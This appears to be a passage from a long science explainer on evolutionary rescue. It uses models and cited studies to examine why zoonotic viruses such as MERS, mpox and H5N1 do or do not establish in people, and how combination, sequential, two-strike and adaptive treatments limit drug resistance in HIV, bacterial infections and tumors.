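In the models, every case after an introduction gives a poorly spreading pathogen another chance to adapt. Real outbreaks are harder to interpret, because a pathogen can begin to spread more widely for three reasons. It may have adapted to people. People may have become easier to infect, through new patterns of contact or a loss of immunity. Or an animal may have passed on a strain that could already spread between people. Only adaptation during transmission chains that would otherwise have ended counts as evolutionary rescue.

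### Estimating R0 from clusters of cases

Investigators rarely learn who infected whom, but they often know how many cases followed each introduction from animals. Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith (2013), in *Inference of R0 and Transmission Heterogeneity from the Size Distribution*, showed that this is enough to estimate R0. Since the average chain has 1/(1 − R0) cases,

R0 = 1 − 1/(average chain size)

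In short transmission chains, R0 equals the share of cases caught from other people. If 100 introductions lead to a total of 150 cases, 50 people caught the infection from someone else, so R0 is 50/150, or about 0.33.

Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith applied the method to mpox, a relative of smallpox that people catch from wild animals. In the early 1980s, surveillance teams in what is now the Democratic Republic of Congo recorded 209 cases in 125 clusters. Some clusters included several people who had caught the virus from animals, so there were 147 separate chains, each starting with one such case. The other 62 cases were caught from other people, which gives an R0 of 0.30, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.21 to 0.42. Treating each cluster as a single chain would have raised the estimate to 0.40.

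The estimate of R0 also depends on which cases investigators miss. If they miss cases at random, chains look shorter than they are and the estimate is too low. If they notice few cases but search thoroughly around each one, they find most of the long chains but overlook many isolated cases, so the estimate is too high. The method works fairly well when investigators find at least 80% of cases.

An unusually long transmission chain may be a sign of adaptation, but superspreading also produces long chains. Based on figures from the 1980s, there is a 95% chance that the largest of 100 mpox chains has fewer than 17 cases. Officials who assumed that everyone was equally infectious would set that limit at 10 and raise false alarms about ordinary chains.

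### What genomes can reveal

Researchers can use genomes to tell whether natural selection on a virus changed before or after the virus began to spread in people. They compare the rate of mutations that alter a protein with the rate of those that don't, and use this to estimate whether selection is mostly removing changes to proteins, favoring them or having little effect.

Havens, Kosakovsky Pond and colleagues (2026) used this approach on influenza A, Ebola, Marburg, mpox, SARS-CoV and SARS-CoV-2 in *Dynamics of natural selection preceding human viral epidemics and pandemics*. According to a review on PREreview, they compared three parts of each virus's family tree: circulation in animals, the branch leading to the human outbreak, and the early outbreak. According to UC San Diego's *Recent Pandemic Viruses Jumped to Humans Without Prior Adaptation*, selection just before the outbreaks looked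 the same as in animals and typically changed only after the virus had begun to spread steadily between people. The method did detect a change in viruses grown in cell cultures or laboratory animals, and in the influenza strain that reappeared in 1977, which researchers have long suspected came from a laboratory.

HyPhy's *Viral selection preceding zoonoses* concludes that the animal ancestor of SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, could already spread between people. *The Three Ts of Pathogen Evolution During Zoonotic Emergence*, by Visher, Evensen and colleagues, describes how more transmissible variants appeared during the pandemic. By then the virus was infecting people worldwide, so these variants sped up a growing epidemic rather than saving one that was dying out.

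Havens and colleagues conclude only that "extensive" adaptation before the jump is unnecessary. Their test could have missed a small but decisive adaptation because it combines changes across the whole genome. The simplest rescue model requires only a single mutation, which might barely affect the result.

Single mutations are also hard to judge by how far they spread. In a small outbreak, chance has more influence than selection, and a variant can become common because the person who carried it to a new city happened to start a large cluster. Visher and colleagues cite a variant from the West African Ebola epidemic of 2013 to 2016 that seemed more transmissible in genetic analyses and cell cultures, but macaques infected with it did not carry or shed more virus.

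### MERS: many introductions and no lasting epidemic

Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS) is a coronavirus disease that people catch from dromedary camels. By 5 October 2026, the World Health Organization (WHO) had received reports of 2,643 confirmed cases since 2012, including 965 deaths, according to TV Azteca's *Coronavirus MERS-CoV* (2026). About 84% of the cases were in Saudi Arabia. (The European count differs slightly: ECDC's *Geographical distribution of confirmed cases of MERS-CoV by reporting country* (2026) gives 2,649 cases and 960 deaths by 3 August.)

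The WHO's regional office divides the Saudi cases into primary ones, which start a chain, and secondary ones, which people caught from other people. The table adds up the yearly figures in WHO EMRO (2026) and leaves out nine cases of unknown origin.

| Period | Primary cases | Secondary cases | Secondary share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–2015 | 601 | 681 | 53% |
| 2016–2019 | 541 | 289 | 35% |
| 2020–2023 | 77 | 10 | 11% |
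| 2024–2025 | 8 | 10 | 56% |

Over the whole period, 45% of cases were secondary, which gives an R0 of about 0.45 and an average chain of 1.8 cases. The true R0 may be higher if some "primary" patients caught the virus from people with mild, undetected infections.

The share of MERS cases caught from another person fell for a decade, but adaptation to people would have raised it. MERS spreads mainly between close contacts and in hospitals, so better infection control is a likely reason for the fall. The apparent rise in 2024 and 2025 is based on only 18 cases, and about six of the 19 people who fell ill worldwide in 2025 were health workers. Hospital spread also explains the longest transmission chain outside the Middle East. In 2015 a single traveler started an outbreak of 186 cases, nearly all in South Korea, which ended within months.

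The 2026 MERS cases look like isolated introductions. Saudi Arabia reported eight by 5 October, in six places, and investigators found no links between them and no secondary cases (Yi, 2026, *世卫组织：沙特通报8例中东呼吸综合征病例*). Only two of the eight patients reported direct contact with camels, so a few short chains may have gone unnoticed. Qatar then reported two cases in men who had worked with camels, and none of their 99 traced contacts became infected (Contagion Live, 2026, *WHO Reports 2 MERS Cases in Qatar, First Since 2022*).

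By Arinaminpathy and McLean's calculation, if each of the 1,227 MERS introductions in Saudi Arabia had a 0.06% chance of starting an epidemic, there would still be a 50% chance that all 1,227 would fail. If each of the 990 secondary cases had a one in 1,000 chance of carrying a strain with an R0 of 1.5, as in the earlier example, there would be a 56% chance of no epidemic. MERS may be unable to adapt easily to people, or it may not have had enough chances to do so.

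### Mpox: from short chains to sustained spread

Mpox, unlike MERS, has moved from short transmission chains to sustained spread between people. In 2013, Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith cited a 20-fold rise in human cases since smallpox was eradicated in the late 1970s, but it was unclear from case counts alone whether more people were catching the virus from animals or from each other. In 2022, the virus spread between people in more than 100 countries, mostly through sexual contact between men. The following year, a different branch of the virus began to spread in the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo, again partly through sexual contact.

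Lost immunity is one explanation. Smallpox vaccination also protects against mpox, and routine vaccination had ended by about 1980, so fewer people were immune each year. This loss of immunity alone would raise R0 from 0.30 to above one only if more than 70% of the people patients met in the early 1980s had been immune.

New patterns of contact could explain the rest of the increase in transmission. In Alexander and Day's example, uneven contact alone was enough to bring R0 close to one. Contact in sexual networks is often this uneven, so a virus that dies out in households may persist in them.

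The genetic evidence for adaptation is weak. Havens and colleagues found no change in selection before mpox emerged. Viruses from 2022 did carry more mutations than expected, but most were of a type that a human antiviral enzyme causes. These mutations indicate that the virus had been passing between people for several years before the global outbreak, but they need not help the virus.

The 1980s estimate also comes from a different branch of the virus than the 2022 outbreak, so comparing the two doesn't show how a single branch changed over time. Both branches later began spreading through sexual networks. Changed contact and waning immunity would explain both events, whereas adaptation would have had to occur separately in each branch. Adaptation is therefore less likely to be the main cause, though it could still have contributed.

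### H5N1: established in cattle but not in people

The H5N1 strain of bird flu has established itself in dairy cattle, a new host. American officials first found it there in March 2024, and by mid-2025 it had reached more than 1,000 herds. Viral genomes show that most of these infections descend from a single introduction from wild birds, probably in late 2023.

Farming practices help to explain the spread. The virus multiplies in the udder, and milking equipment and the movement of cows between farms can carry it to new animals. Other strains from birds entered cattle separately in early 2025, which suggests that the virus needs little adaptation to infect a cow. But infecting a cow is easier than spreading from herd to herd. The first outbreak also went unnoticed for months, so there are few samples from the period when an early adaptation would have occurred.

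In people, H5N1 has produced only isolated cases and short chains. By early 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had confirmed 70 cases in the country, 41 after contact with dairy herds and 24 after contact with poultry, and had found no spread between people. If investigators would have detected any secondary infection, 70 cases without one make an R0 above about 0.04 unlikely. The increase in human cases therefore reflects more contact with infected animals, which introduces the virus into people more often, although there is no sign that it spreads better between them.

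### A test with viruses of bacteria

Researchers can't repeat a human outbreak, but Chabas, Lion and colleagues (2018) ran hundreds of outbreaks in bacteria for *Evolutionary emergence of infectious diseases in heterogeneous host populations*. They used phages, which are viruses that infect and kill bacteria. Some bacteria store a short piece of a phage's DNA and use it to find and destroy matching phages, a defense called CRISPR. A phage escapes if a mutation changes the matching piece of its own DNA.

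The researchers first modeled a phage that enters a partly resistant population. If its R0 is 2.5 when every host is susceptible, it falls to one when 60% are resistant. In one of their examples, 1% of transmissions carry an escape mutation, which costs the phage 20% of its transmission rate. Their formula gives these chances that a single phage starts a lasting outbreak:

| Resistant hosts | Without escape mutations | With escape mutations |
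|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30.0% | 30.3% |
| 60% | 0% | 4.1% |
| 90% | 0% | 0.2% |

Escape mutations make the most difference when the proportion of resistant hosts is near the threshold. The phage can spread without these mutations when few hosts are resistant, and when many are, its transmission chains are so short that a mutation rarely arises in time.

In experiments, Chabas and colleagues mixed susceptible *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* with up to eight resistant strains, each targeting a different part of the phage. Each treatment had 96 replicate populations. About a day after adding phages, they checked whether the phages had multiplied and whether any were escape mutants.

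When half the bacteria were resistant, raising the starting dose of phage from an average of 0.3 to 3,000 per population led to more outbreaks and more escape. When the researchers fixed the dose at about 300 and varied the resistant share from 0% to 100%, escape mutants appeared most often at intermediate shares. Both results held in a second species of bacteria with its own phage. In another experiment, the researchers kept half the bacteria resistant but divided that half equally among one, two, four or eight strains. Escape became rarer as the number of strains rose, because each mutation gave the phage access to a smaller share of the hosts.

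These results support the theory, but many of the escapes were not rescues. In the experiment on diversity, phages multiplied in every population, including those without escape mutants, so they could spread without an escape mutation. Only the populations resistant enough to hold the original phage's R0 below one provide a strict test of rescue. The frequency of escape also differed among the eight resistant strains, perhaps because some escape mutations reduce the phage's fitness more than others.

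### How often has adaptation saved a failing chain?

None of the human outbreaks described here is a proven case of evolutionary rescue. Proof would require evidence that the original strain had an R0 below one, that a descendant had an R0 above one among people with the same contacts and immunity, and that the difference arose while the virus was passing between people. Mpox comes closest because short chains gave way to sustained spread, but contacts and immunity also changed.

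Such cases could still have happened without leaving enough evidence. At an R0 of 0.45, at least 64% of introductions infect only one person, and researchers rarely sequence viruses from short chains. Once an epidemic is under way, every sampled virus descends from the strain that spread. A mutation that arose in the second patient then looks the same as one already present in the virus that the first patient caught from an animal. To tell them apart, researchers would need viruses from the animal source and from the first few patients, and these would usually have to be collected before anyone had a reason to look.

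## Which treatments stop infections from evolving resistance in time?

Doctors treating an infection are trying to prevent evolutionary rescue. Early treatment catches the pathogen population while it is small, and a stronger drug makes the wild type decline faster. If the treatment also keeps the absolute fitness of resistant mutants below one, they can't rescue the pathogen population. Combining drugs helps with this because a mutant that resists one drug still has to survive the others.

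### The arithmetic of combining drugs

Suppose an infection contains 100 million bacteria and one in 10 million is resistant to drug A. The patient has about ten resistant cells before treatment starts, so drug A alone will probably fail. If one in 10 million is resistant to drug B through a separate mutation, only one cell in 100 trillion resists both drugs, and about one patient in a million has such a cell. With a third drug, to which resistance is equally rare and requires another separate mutation, about one patient in 10 trillion has a cell that resists all three.

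Double mutants can also arise during treatment, through the two-step rescue described earlier. If resistance mutations occur once in 10 million births and each drug alone halves the bacterial population every generation, this route adds only a few more patients per million.

Giving the same two drugs one after the other loses most of the benefit. Drug A kills the sensitive cells, but the ten resistant ones can grow back to 100 million. About ten of their descendants will then resist drug B as well, so the second drug is likely to fail too.

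The calculation for combined treatment assumes that resistance to each drug needs its own mutation. In bacteria, one mutation sometimes protects against several drugs, for example by making the cell pump them out faster. If one cell in a billion has such a mutation, about 10% of patients carry at least one such cell, which is roughly 100,000 times the risk from separate mutations. Bacteria can also pass resistance genes to one another. *When does antimicrobial resistance increase bacterial fitness?* points out that in the bacteria that normally live in the body, new mutations matter little for resistance to third-generation cephalosporins (a group of antibiotics) because resistance genes are already so common.

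The calculation also assumes that both drugs reach every cell. Suppose 1% of the bacteria, or a million cells, live in tissue that only drug A reaches. There is about a 10% chance that one of them resists drug A. If its descendants fill the tissue, there is again about a 10% chance that one of them also resists drug B and can spread to the rest of the body. About 1% of patients would then have a doubly resistant cell, 10,000 times as many as if both drugs reached every cell.

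Getting enough of every tuberculosis drug into damaged lung tissue may matter more for preventing resistance than choosing drugs that reach the same areas. *The within-host evolution of antimicrobial resistance in Mycobacterium tuberculosis* describes a study of patients whose second-line treatment had failed, in which higher resistance was associated with low drug concentrations in general. Drugs penetrate some damaged areas better than others, which can leave bacteria exposed to only one effective drug, but the study found this in only a minority of the damaged areas.

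Missed doses can leave a patient who takes two drugs with only one that is effective. If the concentration of drug A halves every 6 hours and that of drug B every 48 hours, two days after the last dose drug A is at 1/256 of its original level and drug B is still at half. As drug B fades, it passes through a range of concentrations, called the mutant selection window, that stop the wild type but not the mutant. A long-lasting drug can stay in this range for days while no other drug is effective.

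### HIV treatment, then and now

The first HIV patients to receive treatment took one drug at a time. Resistance evolved in nearly all of them within six months, and sometimes within weeks, as Feder, Harper and colleagues (2021) recount in *Understanding patterns of HIV multi-drug resistance*. A single mutation was often enough to make the virus resistant. Alexander and colleagues cite a mutation rate of about 3 in 100,000 per site each time the virus copies its genome, so every possible single change arises many times a day in an untreated patient. At that rate, the chance of three particular changes occurring in the same round of copying is about one in 37 trillion.

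Doctors began treating HIV with three drugs together in 1995. Each drug alone can bring the virus's R0 inside the patient (the average number of cells that one infected cell infects) below one. A virus that resists one drug should therefore keep declining under the other two. This strategy suits HIV because no single mutation makes the virus resistant to several classes of drugs.

*The clarifying role of time series data* puts the chance that a patient's HIV would evolve resistance during a year of treatment at over 80% in the early 1990s and under 10% in the early 2010s. In their 2016 study of selective sweeps, Feder and colleagues collected results on how often treatment kept the virus suppressed for about a year. It did so in 5% of patients taking only zidovudine (AZT), one of the first HIV drugs, and in 100% of those on one of the later three-drug combinations.

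Three drugs did not always work as well as the theory predicts. In a trial that the 2021 article reanalyzes, 327 patients took lamivudine, stavudine and nelfinavir, and 79 (24%) had resistant virus within two years. The virus resisted lamivudine alone in 35 of these patients, two drugs in 36, and all three in only eight. Resistance to one drug should not have been enough for the virus to grow. It had apparently acquired its mutations one by one, so lamivudine must have been acting almost alone at some time or in some part of the body.

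Feder and colleagues simulated 1,500 patients for each of two explanations of how resistance evolves during three-drug treatment. In the first simulation, patients missed doses. As in the trial, resistance evolved first to lamivudine, which lasts longer in the body than the other two drugs. But nearly all the resistance appeared in the first year, whereas among 2,692 people in British Columbia who started three-drug treatment between 1996 and 2005, the yearly risk was still above zero after five years or more. In the second simulation, the drugs penetrated poorly into a part of the body that resembled the brain. This produced resistance to lamivudine year after year, but none to the other two drugs. Neither explanation is sufficient alone, and both probably contribute.

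In both simulations, the drug most vulnerable to resistance was the one that lasted longest or penetrated best, because it was left working alone. Partner drugs that last longer or penetrate better should therefore protect it. The trial supports this, because another 326 patients received the same combination with nelfinavir replaced by boosted lopinavir, which lasts longer and penetrates better, and only 19 (6%) had resistant virus within two years. Another study tried to protect a long-lasting class of drugs by giving patients shorter-lived drugs for a while after they stopped taking it, but this did not change the risk of resistance. That may be because, as Pennings argues, resistant variants build up again during any interruption.

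Most HIV patients now take two older drugs along with dolutegravir, which stops the virus from inserting its genes into human DNA. According to WHO's *HIV drug resistance* (2025), more than 95% of adults who stay in care in low- and middle-income countries have the virus suppressed within 6 to 24 months. Surveys in four such countries found dolutegravir resistance in 3.9% to 19.6% of people whose virus was still detectable, with the highest figure in people who had already taken many other drugs. If 5% of all patients have detectable virus and 3.9% of those have resistance, only about one treated patient in 500 has a resistant infection.

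Reported rates of dolutegravir resistance depend heavily on who gets tested. *HIV viral non-suppression and drug resistance among persons who inject drugs* reports major resistance in one of 93 Kenyan samples with detectable virus. *Dolutegravir Resistance in Mozambique* reports it in 51 of 57 samples, but these came from patients who had moved beyond their first treatment and whose virus remained high after they had help taking their pills. Selecting patients this way excludes most people whose virus was high only because they had missed doses.

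Many treatment failures do not involve resistance. In *Low Prevalence of HIV-1 Antiretroviral Resistance Among Patients Experiencing Virological Failure*, a study in the Democratic Republic of Congo, treatment failed in 74 of 603 patients. The researchers could fully assess the virus in 51 of them, and in 50 of those, all three drugs should still have controlled it. These infections had probably persisted because too little of the drugs reached the virus. Persistent infection gives resistance more time to evolve. A modeling study that WHO cites projects that, without countermeasures, dolutegravir resistance among failing treatments in South Africa will rise from 18% in 2023 to 42% by 2035.

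Modern drug combinations can also fail quickly when several risks coincide. O'Connell, von Mollendorff and colleagues (2025), in *Rapid development of drug resistance during initial dolutegravir-based antiretroviral therapy*, describe an infant whose virus was sensitive at first but became highly resistant to all three drugs within 97 days. The infant had a large viral population, a severely weakened immune system and probably too little of the drugs in the blood. In the rescue formula, these conditions correspond to a large starting population and a slow decline.

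### Is a higher dose always better?

Doctors have long followed the advice of Paul Ehrlich, a pioneer of drug treatment, to hit infections hard. A high dose kills sensitive cells quickly, before they can produce many mutants, and may also stop mutants that are only partly resistant. Andrew Read, Troy Day and Silvie Huijben challenged this advice in 2011, arguing that a high dose also removes sensitive cells that would otherwise hold resistant ones back by competing for resources and provoking the immune system.

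Day and Read (2016), in *Does High-Dose Antimicrobial Chemotherapy Prevent the Evolution of Resistance?*, put both effects into one formula. At dose c, the chance that resistance emerges is about 1 − e^(−H), where

H = ∫ λ(t, c) π(t, c) dt − n ln[1 − π(0, c)]

Here λ is the rate at which new resistant mutants arise at time t, π is the chance that a mutant present at that time establishes, and n is the number of resistant cells at the start. The integral runs over the whole treatment and covers new mutations, while the last term covers standing genetic variation. A higher dose lowers λ but can raise π. The table uses invented numbers to show how one effect can outweigh the other.

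| | Low dose | High dose, mutants unaffected | High dose, mutants suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of new mutants | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance that each establishes | 2% | 30% | 1% |
| Chance of resistance, no resistant cells at start | 1% | 3% | 0.1% |
| Chance of resistance, ten resistant cells at start | 19% | 97% | 10% |

A high drug dose is the best choice if it suppresses resistant mutants, but otherwise it is the worst. A high dose that fails to suppress them is more dangerous when resistant cells are already present, because it removes their drug-sensitive competitors and comes too late to prevent the mutations.

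Day and Read simulated infections that the immune system can eventually clear, and found that the best dose depended on how resistant the resistant strain was. When halving its growth took 1.5 times as much drug as halving the wild type's, the highest tolerable dose worked best. When it took twice as much, the lowest effective dose worked best. In the second case, high doses led to fewer outbreaks of the resistant strain than low doses did, but those outbreaks were very large. Most of the outbreaks at low doses were too small to matter to the patient.

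The risk of resistance peaks at intermediate drug doses, because competition keeps resistant cells rare when there is no drug and nothing survives an unlimited dose. Day and Read conclude that the best dose is either the lowest that cures the patient or the highest that the patient can tolerate. They consider the peak at intermediate doses perhaps the most robust finding in the experimental literature. But its position varies with the drug and the microbe, so low doses work better in some experiments and high doses in others.

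Part of the dispute is about when resistance has emerged. A model by Ankomah and Levin favored high doses, but it treated resistance as emerging as soon as a single resistant cell appeared. Day and Read agree that high doses make such cells rarer, but they count only resistant populations large enough to cause symptoms or spread to another person. Competition can prevent a single cell from growing into such a population. Day and Read's measure is more useful for patients and closer to evolutionary rescue.

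Supporters of high doses also aim for the mutant prevention concentration, the lowest concentration that stops every mutant with a single resistance mutation. Above it, the pathogen needs two mutations at once to survive, as it does with two drugs. This works if the drug stays above that concentration everywhere in the body. Missed doses and poor penetration into tissues can prevent that, and for most individual tuberculosis drugs, that concentration is higher than patients can tolerate.

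The argument for low doses has limits too. Day and Read apply it to strains that no tolerable dose can suppress. They accept that high doses are right when treatment can stop the mutants as well, citing combination therapy for HIV as an example. A low dose also needs something else to clear the remaining infection. In their main simulations this was the immune system, which some patients cannot rely on.

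Direct evidence from patients is stronger for shorter treatment than for lower doses. Day and Read cite randomized trials in which short courses of antimicrobial drugs worked as well as long ones for many infections. In some trials, short courses reduced the risk of resistance. A shorter course reduces the time during which resistant cells have an advantage. These cells include harmless bacteria elsewhere in the body that can later pass on their resistance genes. The evidence Day and Read give for using the lowest effective dose comes from animals and crops. In rats with pneumonia, aggressive treatment selected for resistant gut bacteria, while a lower dose treated the lungs equally well and caused less resistance. In experiments on plants, low doses of fungicide best prevented the spread of resistant fungi. Day and Read proposed similar trials in patients that would compare only the highest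 and lowest usable doses.

If doctors cannot eliminate an infection, they may do better to contain it. Hansen, Woods and Read (2017), in *How to Use a Chemotherapeutic Agent*, calculated that keeping some drug-sensitive cells alive can in certain situations more than double the time until treatment fails, even if resistance does not reduce fitness. The idea has also attracted interest in cancer treatment.

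### Switching drugs at the right moment

Resistance to one drug sometimes makes bacteria more sensitive to another, an effect called collateral sensitivity. Giving the drugs in that order could then work, because the first would leave a population that the second can destroy. The earlier calculation suggested that giving drugs one after the other is a poor strategy, but it assumed that cells that survive the first drug are as likely as any others to resist the second.

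*Optimization of sequential therapies to maximize extinction of resistant bacteria* (Molina-Hernández, Cuesta and colleagues, 2026) models when to switch between two drugs. The simulated bacteria could be sensitive to both drugs, resistant to one or resistant to both. Each drug only halved the growth of sensitive cells, which was not enough to clear the infection. A strain resistant to one drug grew at full speed under that drug but at only 2.5% of full speed under the other. Treatment lasted about 100 times as long as an uninhibited cell takes to divide.

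Rapid switching never cleared the infection. Most of the bacteria were still sensitive to both drugs at each switch, so they survived either one. With less than about 20 time units between switches, each switch had almost no chance of causing extinction. The treatment could work only with longer intervals, which gave a resistant strain time to take over. The next switch could then eliminate that strain.

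Success also depended on how completely the strain resistant to the current drug had taken over. A population of 95 of these resistant cells and two fully sensitive ones had about a 55% chance of dying out after the switch to the second drug. Adding a single cell that resisted both drugs cut this chance to about 26%.

Every switch is another chance to clear the infection. If each switch had a 55% chance of clearing it, two would clear it about 80% of the time and three about 91%. But the longer treatment went on, the more often the surviving populations contained doubly resistant cells. For the values in the model, switching about every 42 time units gave the best compromise between clearing the infection and avoiding double resistance.

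The benefit of well-timed switching depended on strong collateral sensitivity in both directions. It nearly disappeared once each resistant strain could grow at more than about 15% of full speed under the other drug. At doses high enough to nearly stop growth, populations died out however often the drugs changed, even without collateral sensitivity. Well-timed switching is therefore most useful where drugs are too weak to work alone, for example in tissue they reach poorly.

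The simulated populations contained about 100 cells, with a resistance mutation rate of one in 1,000. A population that had become resistant to drug A would produce a doubly resistant cell about once every ten generations. A real infection, with 100 million cells and a mutation rate of one in 10 million, would produce about ten per generation, so some would almost certainly be present when the drugs are switched. The strategy could still work if double resistance is unusually hard to evolve or greatly slows growth.

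Collateral sensitivity may also change during treatment, which would make the best time to switch antibiotics harder to predict. Molina-Hernández and colleagues cite laboratory experiments in which sequential treatment suppressed resistance. They suggest testing their own predictions about timing with ciprofloxacin and tobramycin against *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, which reliably shows collateral sensitivity to this pair and seldom becomes resistant to both.

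## Can tumors be eliminated before resistance takes over?

Scans usually detect a tumor only once it contains between 100 million and 10 billion cells. By then, it almost always contains some cells that resist any given drug. In *Evolutionary dynamics of cancer in response to targeted combination therapy*, Bozic, Reiter and colleagues (2013) used a branching process to calculate the number of resistant cells. They based the tumors' rates of growth and shrinkage on data from melanoma patients treated with vemurafenib, a targeted drug that blocks a protein the cancer needs. Before treatment, the tumors grew by about 1% a day, which in the model is the difference between a division rate of 14% a day and a death rate of 13%.

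At these rates, only about 7% of new lineages survive, and a tumor goes through about 14 billion cell divisions to reach a billion cells. Bozic and colleagues assume that 50 different mutations can each make a cell resistant to a typical targeted drug, and that each occurs about once in a billion divisions. The tumor therefore produces about 700 resistant mutants as it grows, and the lineages of about 50 survive. At a billion cells, the tumor contains about 13,000 resistant cells on average.

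If the drug shrinks the sensitive population by 3% a day while the resistant cells grow by 1%, the tumor follows the usual U-shaped curve. It falls below 63 million cells, the study's detection limit, after about three months and reaches a low of about 370,000 cells after ten months. It becomes detectable again after more than two years, so the patient appears to be free of the tumor for most of that time.

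### Two drugs together or one after the other

Combining drugs works against tumors for the same mathematical reason it works against infections. Bozic and colleagues calculate that if no single mutation protects against both drugs, giving them together eliminates 99.9% of billion-cell tumors. Starting the second drug only after a relapse, as doctors often do, fails every time in their calculations, because the regrown tumor already contains about 50 established lineages that resist both drugs.

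If one mutation could protect against both drugs, a billion-cell tumor would produce an average of one established resistant lineage before treatment and another 1/3 while it shrank. The chance of producing none is e^(−4/3), so giving both drugs at once would eliminate only 26% of such tumors.

Many patients have far more than a billion cancer cells. Bozic and colleagues measured every visible metastasis (a tumor that has spread from the original site) in 22 patients and found totals of about 0.9 billion to 260 billion cells per patient. In the model, one drug failed in all 22. Two drugs with no shared resistance mutation had more than a 95% chance of curing each of the eight patients with the fewest cancer cells, but failed 28% of the time in the patient with the most. If one mutation could cause resistance to both drugs, only the three patients with the fewest cells had a real chance of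 a cure, from 12% to 32%.

These figures assume that every cancer cell can regrow the tumor. If only one in 1,000 can, resistance is about 1,000 times less likely to develop. Bozic and colleagues suggest that this may explain why the targeted drug imatinib works so well against chronic myeloid leukemia. In solid tumors, the share of cells that can regrow the tumor usually seems to be above 5% and may be close to 100%. The model doesn't apply to treatments that make the immune system attack the tumor, because immune cells can multiply and evolve too.

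### Striking a second time while the tumor is small

Patients may not tolerate two drugs at once. In 2019, Robert Gatenby, Jingsong Zhang and Joel Brown proposed a different way to eliminate a tumor, in which doctors switch drugs before the relapse, while few cells remain. Patil, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing evolutionary rescue in cancer using two-strike therapy*, used rescue theory to work out the best time to switch. In their model, the chance of elimination is

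P(elimination) = e^(−π(A + B + C))

where A is the number of cells that already resist the second treatment at the time of the switch, B is the number of doubly resistant mutants that arose during the first treatment, and C is the number of mutants resistant to the second treatment that arise after the switch. All three are averages, and π is each such cell's chance of establishment.

The table applies this formula to the paper's main example, without competition between cells. The tumor starts with a million sensitive cells, 100 cells that resist only the first treatment, and 100 that resist only the second. Resistance halves a cell's division rate, and π is about 80%.

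| Second treatment starts | Tumor size | A | B | C | Chance of elimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 3, still shrinking | 37,000 | 0.97 | 0.002 | 0.08 | 43% |
| Day 7, near the low point | 2,100 | 0.004 | 0.01 | 0.004 | 99% |
| Day 15, growing again | 41,000 | 0 | 0.26 | 0.06 | 77% |
| Day 23, back to a million | 1,000,000 | 0 | 6.3 | 1.6 | 0.2% |

An early switch fails mainly because the first treatment has not yet killed all the cells that resist the second. A late switch fails mainly because cells that resist the first treatment have had time to multiply and mutate again. The second process is slower in this example, so switching somewhat late is safer than switching somewhat early. (Sensitive cells in the model divide about once a day, much faster than in the melanomas, so a real tumor would take longer to go through these stages.)

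Dabi, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary rescue model informs strategies for driving cancer cell populations to extinction*, reached a similar conclusion with a different model. They simulated 50 patients and repeated each patient's second treatment 100 times from the same starting point. Switching to the second treatment when the tumor was at its smallest, or shortly after, generally worked best. The chance of elimination was over 90% if the switch came after the tumor had grown by 10% from its smallest size, and about 80% if it had grown by 150%.

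The outcome depended almost entirely on whether any cells resistant to the second drug were present when treatment switched to it. In a larger set of simulations with the best timing, treatment eliminated 99% of populations that had no such cells, and none of those in which such cells made up more than 0.1%. Dabi and colleagues caution that real tumors, which are much larger than their simulated ones, may contain resistant cells at frequencies too low for the simulations to represent.

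In an earlier model by Gatenby and colleagues, the second treatment worked best when given while the tumor was still shrinking. Patil and colleagues attribute their different result mainly to an Allee effect in that model, which made even fully resistant cells decline once the tumor was small enough. The second treatment therefore only had to push the tumor below that size. Without an Allee effect, a single resistant cell can regrow the tumor, so the second treatment has to leave none that will multiply and persist.

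Tumor size seriously limits two-strike treatment. In the model of Patil and colleagues, a tumor must have no more than about seven million cells at the start to have a 95% chance of elimination, and most scans can't detect a tumor that small. Above 100 million cells, the chance never exceeds 40%. The model deliberately assumes many resistant cells at the start and uses a high mutation rate. With the growth and mutation rates that Bozic and colleagues used, the same counting method gives a billion-cell tumor about a 90% chance of elimination if doctors switch drugs when the tumor is smallest and no mutation protects against both drugs. Whether the strategy can work in detectable tumors therefore depends heavily on how often resistance arises, which varies between cancers and drugs.

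By that calculation, a well-timed switch is much better than waiting for a relapse but not quite as good as giving both drugs together at full strength. Dabi and colleagues found that two-strike treatment did better than a combination when some mutations protected against both drugs. But they kept the two-strike doses high and varied the doses in the combination, so the comparison depends on how much of each drug patients can tolerate at once.

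Doctors also have to identify when the tumor is at its smallest, even though it may be too small to see. In prostate cancer, they can follow prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein whose level in the blood roughly tracks the number of cancer cells. For other cancers, they may have to switch treatments on a fixed schedule. Patil and colleagues list three small trials of the strategy, in metastatic rhabdomyosarcoma (a soft-tissue cancer), prostate cancer and breast cancer. The first began recruiting in 2020, and the prostate trial is due to run until 2027.

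### Keeping sensitive cells alive

When a cure is unlikely, doctors can try to contain the tumor. Adaptive therapy pauses treatment while many sensitive cells are still alive, so that they compete with the resistant ones for space and nutrients. As West, Kim and colleagues explain in *A survey of open questions in adaptive therapy*, it differs from ordinary intermittent treatment because the doctor adjusts the dose or timing to each patient's tumor instead of following a fixed timetable. The aim is to delay rescue, since resistant cells usually remain and can take over later.

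Zhang, Cunningham and colleagues (2022), in *Evolution-based mathematical models significantly prolong response to abiraterone*, use a standard model of competition between species to describe this. Let S and R be the numbers of sensitive and resistant cells, K the largest number that the body can support, and α the effect of one sensitive cell on the growth of resistant cells, relative to the effect of one resistant cell. The growth rate of the resistant population is then proportional to

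1 − (R + αS)/K

If α is 1, sensitive cells can only slow the growth of resistant ones. In a tumor at 75% of its maximum size, resistant cells grow at a quarter of their full rate. If α is 6, a small resistant population shrinks whenever sensitive cells fill more than a sixth of the available capacity.

### The prostate cancer pilot

Zhang and colleagues tested adaptive therapy at the Moffitt Cancer Center in Florida, in men whose prostate cancer had spread and no longer responded to standard hormone treatment. The drug was abiraterone, which blocks the production of testosterone. Each man stopped taking it once his PSA had fallen by more than half and started again when his PSA returned to its original level.

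The 17 men in the pilot went a median of 33.5 months before scans showed that the cancer had progressed, compared with 14.3 months for 16 men who took the drug continuously. Median survival was 58.5 months, compared with 31.3. On average, the men in the adaptive group spent 46% of their time in the trial off the drug. By January 2022, the cancer had progressed in all 16 men on continuous treatment, while four men in the adaptive group were still cycling on and off the drug without progression after more than four years. In most of the others in that group, the cancer had progressed despite the pauses.

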